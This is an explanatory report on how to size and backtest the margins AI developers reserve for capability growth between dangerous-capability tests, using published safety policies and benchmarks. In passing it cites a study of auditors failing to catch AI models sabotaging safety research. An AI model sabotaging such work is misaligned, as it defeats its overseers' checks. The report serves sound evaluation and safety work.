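# Backtesting allowances for AI capability growth against past frontier model releases

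## What a growth allowance is and how its size is set

A growth allowance is the part of a safety margin that an AI developer reserves for capability its models may gain between one safety test and the next. It is part of an approach to managing severe risks that leading developers have adopted since 2023. A developer sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, and periodically tests how close its models are to it. These abilities include helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks without human guidance, and automating AI research. Typical safeguards are filters on a model's answers and tighter security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' published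 rules for managing risks this way.

A model's capability keeps growing between tests. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, described this problem in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers train models in discrete sizes. Testing a model halfway through training takes extra effort, and a serious test can take a long time because the testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first, that is, train it further on the kind of task in question. A company that means to stop short of a threshold may therefore overshoot it and find out only at the next test, with its safeguards still unfinished.

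As a remedy, the developer sets an early alarm, which is a test result below the threshold, and acts when a model reaches it. The distance from that alarm to the level of real concern is the safety buffer, and the growth allowance is one part of it. The allowance has to cover the jump, which is the gain between the last model assessed and the next one. A jump larger than the allowance is a miss, and the excess is the shortfall. A huge allowance would prevent misses, but it would trigger heavy safeguards, or a pause, for models that do not need them. Backtesting an allowance means computing it from the data that existed on some past date and comparing it with the jump that followed.

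A growth allowance is meant to get work on safeguards done before tests show that a model may need them, because a developer may get little warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that after a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out critical cyber capability, a level at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that this evidence, together with a security incident and rapid research progress, had made the company's work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

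### Growth, test noise and weak elicitation

A safety buffer also has to cover errors in assessing the model as it is on the day of the test. Some of this is measurement error, because a test with few tasks can give a different score on a second run. The rest comes from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Someone who steals or misuses the model may try harder than the testers did. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked techniques as basic as letting the model reason step by step. OpenAI's 2025 rules treat any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

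Better testing shrinks both of those errors. It does nothing about growth: a perfect measurement of January's model leaves June's model unmeasured.

Some capability gains could count toward either the elicitation margin or the growth allowance. For example, outsiders can invent better tools for a model whose weights stay the same. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes headroom for a model that customers fine-tune or thieves steal in the months after testing. A gain counts as growth if someone invented the technique behind it after the test date, and belongs to the elicitation margin if the technique already existed but the testers left it out. This distinction matters in a backtest because a large, unused elicitation margin can absorb a jump that the growth allowance alone would not have covered.

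### Scales on which to measure growth

Nobody can directly measure how close a model is to enabling a catastrophe, so developers use a proxy, a test score that stands in for the dangerous capability. The allowance has the same units as the proxy.

The early policies measured growth in effective compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute is the amount an older training method would have needed to reach the same performance. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a simple example. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its methods need only half the compute for a given result, effective compute has grown 4x. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar example for a whole year, in which 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms make 9x. The 9x figure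 is illustrative, not measured, but it helps in converting between effective compute and calendar time. At that rate, effective compute grows 4x in about seven and a half months and 1.7x in three months.

The weak point is the phrase "the same performance", because the result depends on how performance is measured. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking a model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR points out that measures based on text prediction miss improvements that developers make after the main training stage, and gives reasoning models as the example. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to work through a problem at length before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. A reasoning model can solve far harder problems than its predecessor without predicting text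 any better, so its effective compute would hardly increase if measured by prediction loss.

Time horizon is a scale closer to what worries people about autonomous systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. To compute it, METR times experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The frontier here is the best score that any model, or any model from one developer, has reached by a given date. Because the frontier's horizon has grown roughly exponentially, doubling time is a natural measure of its speed.

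The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that the research group Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks at once. The fit estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single capability score for each model, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It also reduces the problem of saturation, because harder benchmarks can still separate models that score too high on older ones to be told apart. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI.

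### The formula, with a small example

Once there is a proxy, a simple rule gives the size of the allowance:

A = g·T + z·s

Here g is the growth rate of the frontier and T is the time, or the compute, between assessments. Their product is the gain the trend predicts. The scatter, s, is the standard deviation of actual gains around that prediction, and z is the number of standard deviations the developer chooses to allow for. The formula requires a scale on which gains add, as they do in ECI points. Time horizons and effective compute grow by multiplication, so one takes their logarithms and measures gains in doublings.

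In an invented example, the frontier's time horizon doubles every eight months, and a developer starts a new round of tests every three months. Each round takes a month. T should run until the developer has a result to act on, so it is 3 + 1 = 4 months, and the expected growth is 4/8 = 0.5 doublings. If past gains have scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, and the developer picks z = 1.64, the second term is 1.64 × 0.3 = 0.49. The allowance is therefore 0.99 doublings, or close to a factor of two. If the threshold is at tasks of 16 hours, the alarm should be set at about 8 hours. If the developer started rounds every six months instead of every three, the allowance would rise to 1.37 doublings and the alarm would move down to about 6 hours.

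The value 1.64 comes from the normal distribution. If gains follow that distribution around the trend, 95 percent of jumps will be no larger than the allowance, a share called the coverage. With z at zero, coverage would be about half, since about half of all jumps exceed an accurate trend. A developer chooses z by deciding how often it will accept a jump larger than the allowance, a judgment that can't be derived from data.

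More frequent testing lowers g·T but may not lower z·s. Much of the scatter may come from single releases that are much better than the one before, and testing more often splits such a jump into smaller steps only if the developer also tests during training. Both g and s are estimated from past models, and a new training method can make those estimates unreliable.

### Anthropic's 4x interval and 6x buffer

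Anthropic's September 2023 policy contains the fullest published allowance with explicit numbers. The company committed to testing its models for the next level of danger after every 4x increase in effective compute, during a training run if necessary, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed to design the tests to trigger 6x below the level of real concern.

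If the alarm is set at 1 unit of effective compute, the threshold is at 6. In the worst case, a test finds the model just under the alarm, at 0.99 units, so it passes and training continues. The next test comes at four times that amount, just under 4 units, and triggers the alarm. Effective compute can then grow by only about 1.5x (6 ÷ 4) before the model reaches the threshold.

Anthropic wanted this remainder so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. How long it lasts depends on the run. If the chips and training method stay the same, a run that took 40 days to reach the test point needs another 20 to increase its total compute by 50%. If testing took a month and training never paused, the model would cross the threshold before the results were in.

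The advantage of this design over the general formula is that a developer that schedules its tests by effective compute chooses the growth between tests, so it does not have to forecast a growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, the 4x interval takes up 77 percent of the 6x buffer. The rest has to cover the time that testing takes, which leaves no separate term for scatter. The scheme therefore works only if dangerous capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, so that a 6x increase adds about the same capability wherever it starts. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, six months before the policy took effect, was an obvious case for testing that assumption.

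Anthropic gave less justification for the three-month rule. It gave no figure for how much capability three months of better fine-tuning and tools might add, and in 2025 it said it still had no metric for this, which is why it counted such gains in calendar time. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that for higher levels of danger it might test every 2x, or enlarge the buffer to account for the pace of post-training and elicitation techniques.

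Turning 6x into a pass mark was harder still. For autonomy, the 2023 policy described tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the alarm. Anthropic called the 50 percent mark a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but published no calculation connecting it to 6x compute. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on empirical observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal as long as capability improved smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

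### What replaced the 6x buffer

Version 2 of the policy, from October 15, 2024, kept the 4x interval, lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the 6x figure. Anthropic explains in the current version's changelog that the three-month interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough "to make confident predictions about the precise buffer we should require". One round of tests had also finished three days late.

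Anthropic replaced the buffer with a judgement. Under version 2.1, it would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full, meaning a 4x increase in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. If so, Anthropic would carry out a full assessment, ideally within about a month. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques, and to include an informal forecast of how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

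The longer interval was not reckless in itself. At the illustrative pace of 9x a year, six months plus a month of testing means about 3.6x growth, which a 6x buffer would still have covered. The bigger problem was that outsiders could no longer check the allowance, because it rested on an informal, unpublished forecast.

Version 3, a complete rewrite from February 2026, relies even less on numbers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risks of its models as a whole. Between reports, it analyses any model it releases that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It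 does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The current policy has no compute interval or stated buffer, and Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly". The buffer addressed the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists among its limitations.

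### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the EU

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, also gave a numerical allowance. The company aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. According to a footnote, the early-warning tests should be ones that a model will confidently pass before it is within 6x of compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind thus stated a buffer for fine-tuning in the same units as the testing interval. But the buffer is only as large as the interval, so a model that narrowly fails the early-warning tests in one round can be about to reach the critical level by the next, with no margin for the time that testing takes.

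Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, does not give these figures in its account of testing. The company now sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment, and may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is faster than the buffer allows for. It makes a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model and repeats it for later versions only if they bring a material gain. Because this schedule follows releases, T is not fixed, so g·T cannot be calculated in advance.

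OpenAI chose the shortest compute interval of the three. In its first framework, a beta version from December 2023, it promised to evaluate its frontier models at every 2x increase in effective compute during training (quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). By 2025, compute had become a less reliable guide to when models needed testing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning now improved the company's models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests had to keep pace. The revised framework combines frequent automated tests with rarer, more rigorous ones, and gives no number for the margin.

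| Rules | When tests or reports fall due | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4x effective compute; every 3 months | 6x |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6x effective compute; every 3 months of fine-tuning | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At 4x effective compute or 6 months of new methods | A judgement, with informal forecasts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Frequent automated tests, rarer deep ones | No figure |
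| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first release; again after material gains | A "safety buffer" without a figure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months; extra analyses for much stronger models | No figure |

Companies that don't state the size of their buffer often don't state how much risk they will accept either, and without that there is no principled way to choose z. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. They also argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

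The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code explicitly requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take several things into account, including capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code sets no size or formula for the margin, but it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things signatories should consider. For a growth allowance, that means checking how past allowances would have performed.

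## Which jump the allowance has to cover, and on what measure

In a backtest, the size of the jump depends on which two models are compared and on the test and units used to measure it. Changing either the models or the measure can turn an allowance that falls short into one that covers the jump.

GPT-5 illustrates the first choice. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI and give model scores in its original, unscaled units. They put GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65, the last two at high reasoning settings, and estimate that the frontier grows by 0.55 units a year. OpenAI released the three models in February, April and August 2025. Measured from GPT-4.5, the jump to GPT-5 is 0.56 in a little over five months, when the trend predicts about 0.24. Measured from o3, it is 0.14 in just under four months, when the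 trend predicts about 0.17. An allowance equal to trend growth fails badly in the first case and is large enough in the second. (This is only an illustration, because the growth rate comes from data that include GPT-5.)

### Four ways to count a jump

The allowance has to cover growth between tests, which may not coincide with releases. Jumps between releases are the easiest to count, since release dates and many scores are public. Suppose a new release is 1.2 doublings of time horizon above the last one, and the developer's allowance is 0.8. Counted by releases, the allowance was too small. But if the developer also tested the new model partway through training, when it was 0.5 doublings above its predecessor, the allowance had to cover 0.5 doublings and then 0.7, and it was large enough both times.

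The jump from one release to the next can also understate the growth between full assessments. If a developer releases three versions, each 0.4 doublings better than the last, and fully assesses only the third, capability has grown by 1.2 doublings since the previous full assessment.

The test-to-test definition is therefore the one that fits both the purpose of the allowance and the T in the formula. But developers seldom publish results from the middle of a training run, so outsiders usually have to backtest on releases. A miss found that way shows that the allowance would have been too small for a developer that tested only at release.

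The size of the jump also depends on whose models are counted. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67, which is 0.27 above Claude 2.0 but only 0.07 above the first GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year before. A trailing developer can catch up using methods that others have already shown to work, so its steps can be much larger than the frontier's, and an allowance based on the frontier's steps may be too small for it. A company's own safety policy should therefore use the company's own models, while a government or hospital that has to cope with whatever arrives first should use the whole frontier.

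The smallest unit is the checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw a jump between checkpoints in 2026. It had evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April and offered to selected organisations for securing their software. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

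AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. This one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which adds that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases".

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints had been equally good at The Last Ones, and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still have led by three or more about 18 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and separates an "early" internal checkpoint from the "April" version that Anthropic gave its partners. The early checkpoint was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the April version was far better, about seven months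 ahead of the trend. Some people who argued that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint.

The same mistake could occur in a backtest, where an allowance may be large enough for one checkpoint but too small for another with the same name. If the developer assesses an earlier checkpoint and then deploys a later one, the growth allowance has to cover any gain between them.

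### Tests that stand in for dangerous abilities

The second choice is the proxy. In biology, one of the main public candidates is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To keep truly dangerous facts out of a public dataset, they asked about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of what an attacker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. A low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues note that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine facts into the steps that a weapon requires.

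The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to practice because its questions are about troubleshooting complex virology experiments. A model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists when the test appeared in 2025. But it is still a written test, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such benchmarks miss manual skill and do not show whether a novice can get the right answer out of a model and act on it.

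*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with 40 tasks from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. It rates each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to nearly 25 hours. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved no task that had taken people more than 11 minutes. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test by spring 2026, so Cybench can no longer measure the size of a jump at the frontier.

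AISI calculates a time horizon like METR's, but for 80 percent success, from its private suite of hacking tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. The limit understates what models can do, but without it they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, including one that takes an expert 12 hours. When a model always succeeds on the longest tasks, the suite can show that a jump was large but not how large.

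Hacking also involves more than one ability, and Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness in software from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Most cybersecurity benchmarks measure exploit building, where Mythos Preview was a major advance. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

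The usual proxy for autonomy is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It combines results from HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems. The measured change between models depends heavily on the tasks. Between the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average success rose from 46 to 58 percent on HCAST but fell from 11 to 4 percent on RE-Bench.

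In a 2026 analysis of its suite of about 230 tasks, METR says the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. The curve-fitting can also produce odd results near the top of the range. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

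The ECI measures general ability, and almost none of its benchmarks test cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI scales this index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so it can be used to detect a one-off jump in hacking ability but not to tell whether hacking has been improving faster than other skills over the long run.

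| Proxy | Field | First available | Available before GPT-4 (March 2023)? | Before o1 (September 2024)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biology, chemistry, hacking | March 2024 | No | Yes, by six months |
| Cybench | Hacking | August 2024 | No | Yes, by a few weeks |
| METR's time horizon | Autonomy | March 2025 | No | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Biology | 2025 | No | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General ability | Late 2025 | No | No |
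| AISI's cyber time horizon | Hacking | By November 2025 | No | No |

Nobody could have fitted a trend on any of these proxies before GPT-4. Before o1, a developer could have tested its older models on WMDP or, in the last few weeks before o1's release, on Cybench, but it could not have used the Virology Capabilities Test or a time horizon. Researchers have since scored old models on newer tests, which shows how large the early jumps were but not what anyone could have predicted at the time. Only the 2026 jump in hacking came after AISI had estimated a trend on a hacking test.

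### Percentage points, log-odds, index points and doublings

The allowance formula adds gains together, so it assumes that a unit of gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Percentage points do not meet this assumption, because every test has a floor and a ceiling. A common remedy is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where small differences in score can reflect large differences between models.

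In an invented example, a developer tests three successive models for a dangerous skill at equal intervals. It sets its allowance a fifth above the average past gain, then tests a fourth model.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | | −0.41 | |
| Second | 55% | 15 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Third | 70% | 15 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Fourth | 87% | 17 | 1.90 | 1.05 |

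In percentage points, the average past gain is 15 and the allowance is 18, which covers the jump of 17. In log-odds, the average is 0.63 and the allowance is 0.75, so the jump of 1.05 exceeds the allowance by 0.30. The fourth model's odds of success are nearly three times the third's, whereas each earlier step less than doubled the odds. The results reverse when scores start near the bottom of a test. If the four scores were 2, 6, 16 and 38 percent, the allowance would clearly miss the last jump in points but cover it in log-odds, where that jump is about the same size as the earlier ones.

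The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 1. On a single benchmark, C − D is therefore the log-odds of the score divided by α. Fitting many benchmarks together reduces the influence of each one's peculiarities. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New data can slightly shift the ECI scores of older models.

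*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these units depend on the choice of a logistic curve, which is a convention. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well, and each implies different distances between models. Changing the curve would leave the broad trend much the same but alter the gaps between particular models. This is a problem for a backtest because a jump is one of those gaps. The essay also suggests that part of the ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, came from a wave of new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning that separate such models more sharply. It describes the evidence for this as far from conclusive.

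The formula measures time horizons in doublings, not minutes, because a step between versions can look implausibly large in minutes. For example, the essay gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, which is a large but believable step.

The logarithm of the horizon correlates fairly well with the other measures. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of total score on METR's tasks, by the essay's estimate, and to roughly 5 ECI points, by Epoch AI's estimate when it launched the index. Ho and colleagues' capability score explained 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Converting between measures this way is good enough for a trend over several years, but it can be well off for a single model, and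 therefore for a single jump.

None of these four scales is the true one, but some suit forecasting better than others. Multiplying a growth rate by a length of time makes sense only on a scale where past gains were roughly equal over equal periods, which anyone can check with data from before the as-of date. Whoever runs the backtest should use that check to choose the scale before looking at the jump, because choosing afterwards makes it too easy to pick one that gives the preferred verdict. A verdict that is the same on all four scales deserves the most trust.

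### Whether a general index can stand in for a hazard

The allowance could be set on a general capability index, which covers more models and more years than tests of dangerous abilities, since those tests are new and saturate quickly. Some evidence supports this. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extracted a general capability score from twelve benchmarks and compared it with scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, across a set of chat models. The rank correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. The paper prints these with a minus sign because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety. WMDP scores correlated about as strongly with training compute, from 0.83 to 0.91. Epoch AI also found that ordinary benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories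 and 0.79 within a category.

But these correlations compare models' capability levels, and an allowance has to cover the jump from one model to the next. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations, since models built years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Two abilities can both rise steeply over five years, correlate strongly, and still make their biggest jumps at different times. Justifying an allowance based on a general index would require showing that gains in the index coincide with gains in the hazard from one model to the next, which neither of these analyses tests.

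*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. It gives the harmless example of models suddenly becoming much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides a more recent case, in which models had to predict the results of experiments. Across nine models, success correlated with the ECI at 0.86. Adding a tenth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cut the correlation to 0.51 because Astra did worse than its ECI score implied. The comparison used only six experiments, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows how one new model can depart from a pattern that looked firm. Underperformance like Astra's is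 harmless, but an allowance has to cover a model that is much better at something dangerous than its ECI score suggests.

How likely that is depends on why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

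In Epoch AI's data, one dominant dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Epoch AI calls a second, weaker and statistically borderline dimension "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at tasks that require acting on a computer and worse at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents.

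A general index looks like a reasonable guide to how fast hazardous knowledge grows, because models pick up that knowledge from broad training. It is a poor guide for a skill that developers may train deliberately, and worst for hacking, which the ECI barely measures. In a contingent world, a company's models could get much better at building exploits while their general scores hardly moved.

### Predicting human uplift from benchmark scores

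Another approach is to measure harm more directly and use benchmarks only to fill the gaps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, start from uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives its user. They express it as a ratio, U, of how well people perform a task with the model to how well they perform it with ordinary tools such as web search. Trials with human participants take months, too long to repeat for every new version. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a regression of the form

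U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β shows how much uplift changes with it. Researchers would fit the equation to models that have been through trials, then estimate U for a new model from its scores. They would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the estimate passes a set limit. Biology and hacking would each have their own predictors. A developer could then state its growth allowance in units of uplift, which are much closer to the actual concern than percentage points on a quiz.

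The obstacle is a shortage of data. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of which give no figure for uplift. The other five report uplift ratios from 0.94, which means no help, to 2.5. Anthropic measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, and got 2.1, then 1.5. When two measurements of one model differ that much, a regression on a handful of models gives little information about the jump to the next one.

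Uplift also depends on the task. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core steps, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Both studies used leading models from around mid-2025. A regression fitted to the computer tasks would have predicted far more help in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

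Even with plenty of trials, the method would be least reliable for large jumps, when a developer most needs it. A model that makes such a jump will often score higher than every model in the fit, so the regression would have to extrapolate.

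## Testing an allowance with only the data of its time

Once the models and the scale are fixed, the standard way to run a backtest is a walk-forward test, which repeats one calculation at a series of past dates and allows each round to use only earlier data. Developers can run it on their own models, as Anthropic has done. For a growth allowance it has six steps:

1. Fix an as-of date, such as the day on which a developer finished assessing a model.
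2. Collect the scores that were public by that date, as they stood then. A developer can add its own unpublished scores.
3. Fit the trend to those scores. This gives the growth rate, g, and the scatter around it, s.
4. Compute the allowance, g·T + z·s.
5. Measure the jump from the last model assessed to the next one. If the jump is larger than the allowance, record a miss and the shortfall.
6. Move the as-of date forward to the next assessment, add the new score to the data and repeat.

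If a developer tests only at release, T is still unknown on the as-of date, so the backtest should use a typical past gap or state that it treats the actual gap as known.

In an invented example, a developer assesses six models at equal intervals. Their time horizons grow by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.7 doublings from one model to the next. The developer sets its allowance at the average past gain plus 1.64 standard deviations. It needs at least two gains to calculate a standard deviation, so the test starts after the third model.

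| Gains known on the as-of date | Allowance | Next jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.6 | Miss, shortfall 0.03 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 | Miss, shortfall 0.84 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.7 | Covered |

The large jump more than doubles the allowance, but only for the following round. Ignoring the dates and calculating a single allowance from all five gains gives 1.46, which covers every jump except the largest and misses that one by only 0.04. Both calculations use the same data and formula, but hindsight removes nearly all of the shortfall in the second.

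### How hindsight gets into a backtest

Letting later models into the fit, as in that example, is the most obvious mistake, and it also matters in real data. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier's capability scores and found that growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Their trend for the whole period is 0.55 units a year. Over the six months after the bend, the earlier slope predicts a gain of 0.18 units, the whole-period trend predicts 0.28, and the later slope gives 0.34. A backtest that used the whole-period trend would therefore hide more than half of the gap between the earlier slope's prediction and the later slope's gain.

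Nobody could have detected the bend in April 2024. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data, it usually took two to three months to pick up a doubling of growth. It also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that contained none, so even a bend found years later may not be real.

The outcome period can also start too early. *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) describes a bug in an earlier study, which measured the outcome over a period that ended near the forecast date instead of one that started after it. A naive forecast that the recent past would continue therefore looked far better than a real forecasting model, and fixing the bug reversed the finding. The equivalent mistake with an allowance is to include in the next jump a gain that the developer had already measured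 by the as-of date.

A subtler problem is choosing benchmarks because models later improved on them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) covers backtests of language models as forecasters, but much of its discussion applies to any backtest. People who write test questions afterwards from news reports favour events that happened. If a company closes early in 2025, few articles later that year will mention it, so hardly anyone will write a question about its autumn revenue, even though a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question.

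Benchmarks are probably selected in a similar way. The 2024 tests that people still discuss tend to be those on which models later made striking progress. Picking them exaggerates the jumps and makes past allowances look too small, whereas including later models in the fit makes allowances look better than they were. These errors may not cancel out. A written rule for choosing benchmarks helps, such as using every hacking benchmark that had scores for at least five models on the as-of date. For the same reason, step 6 moves on to the next model, whether or not it became famous.

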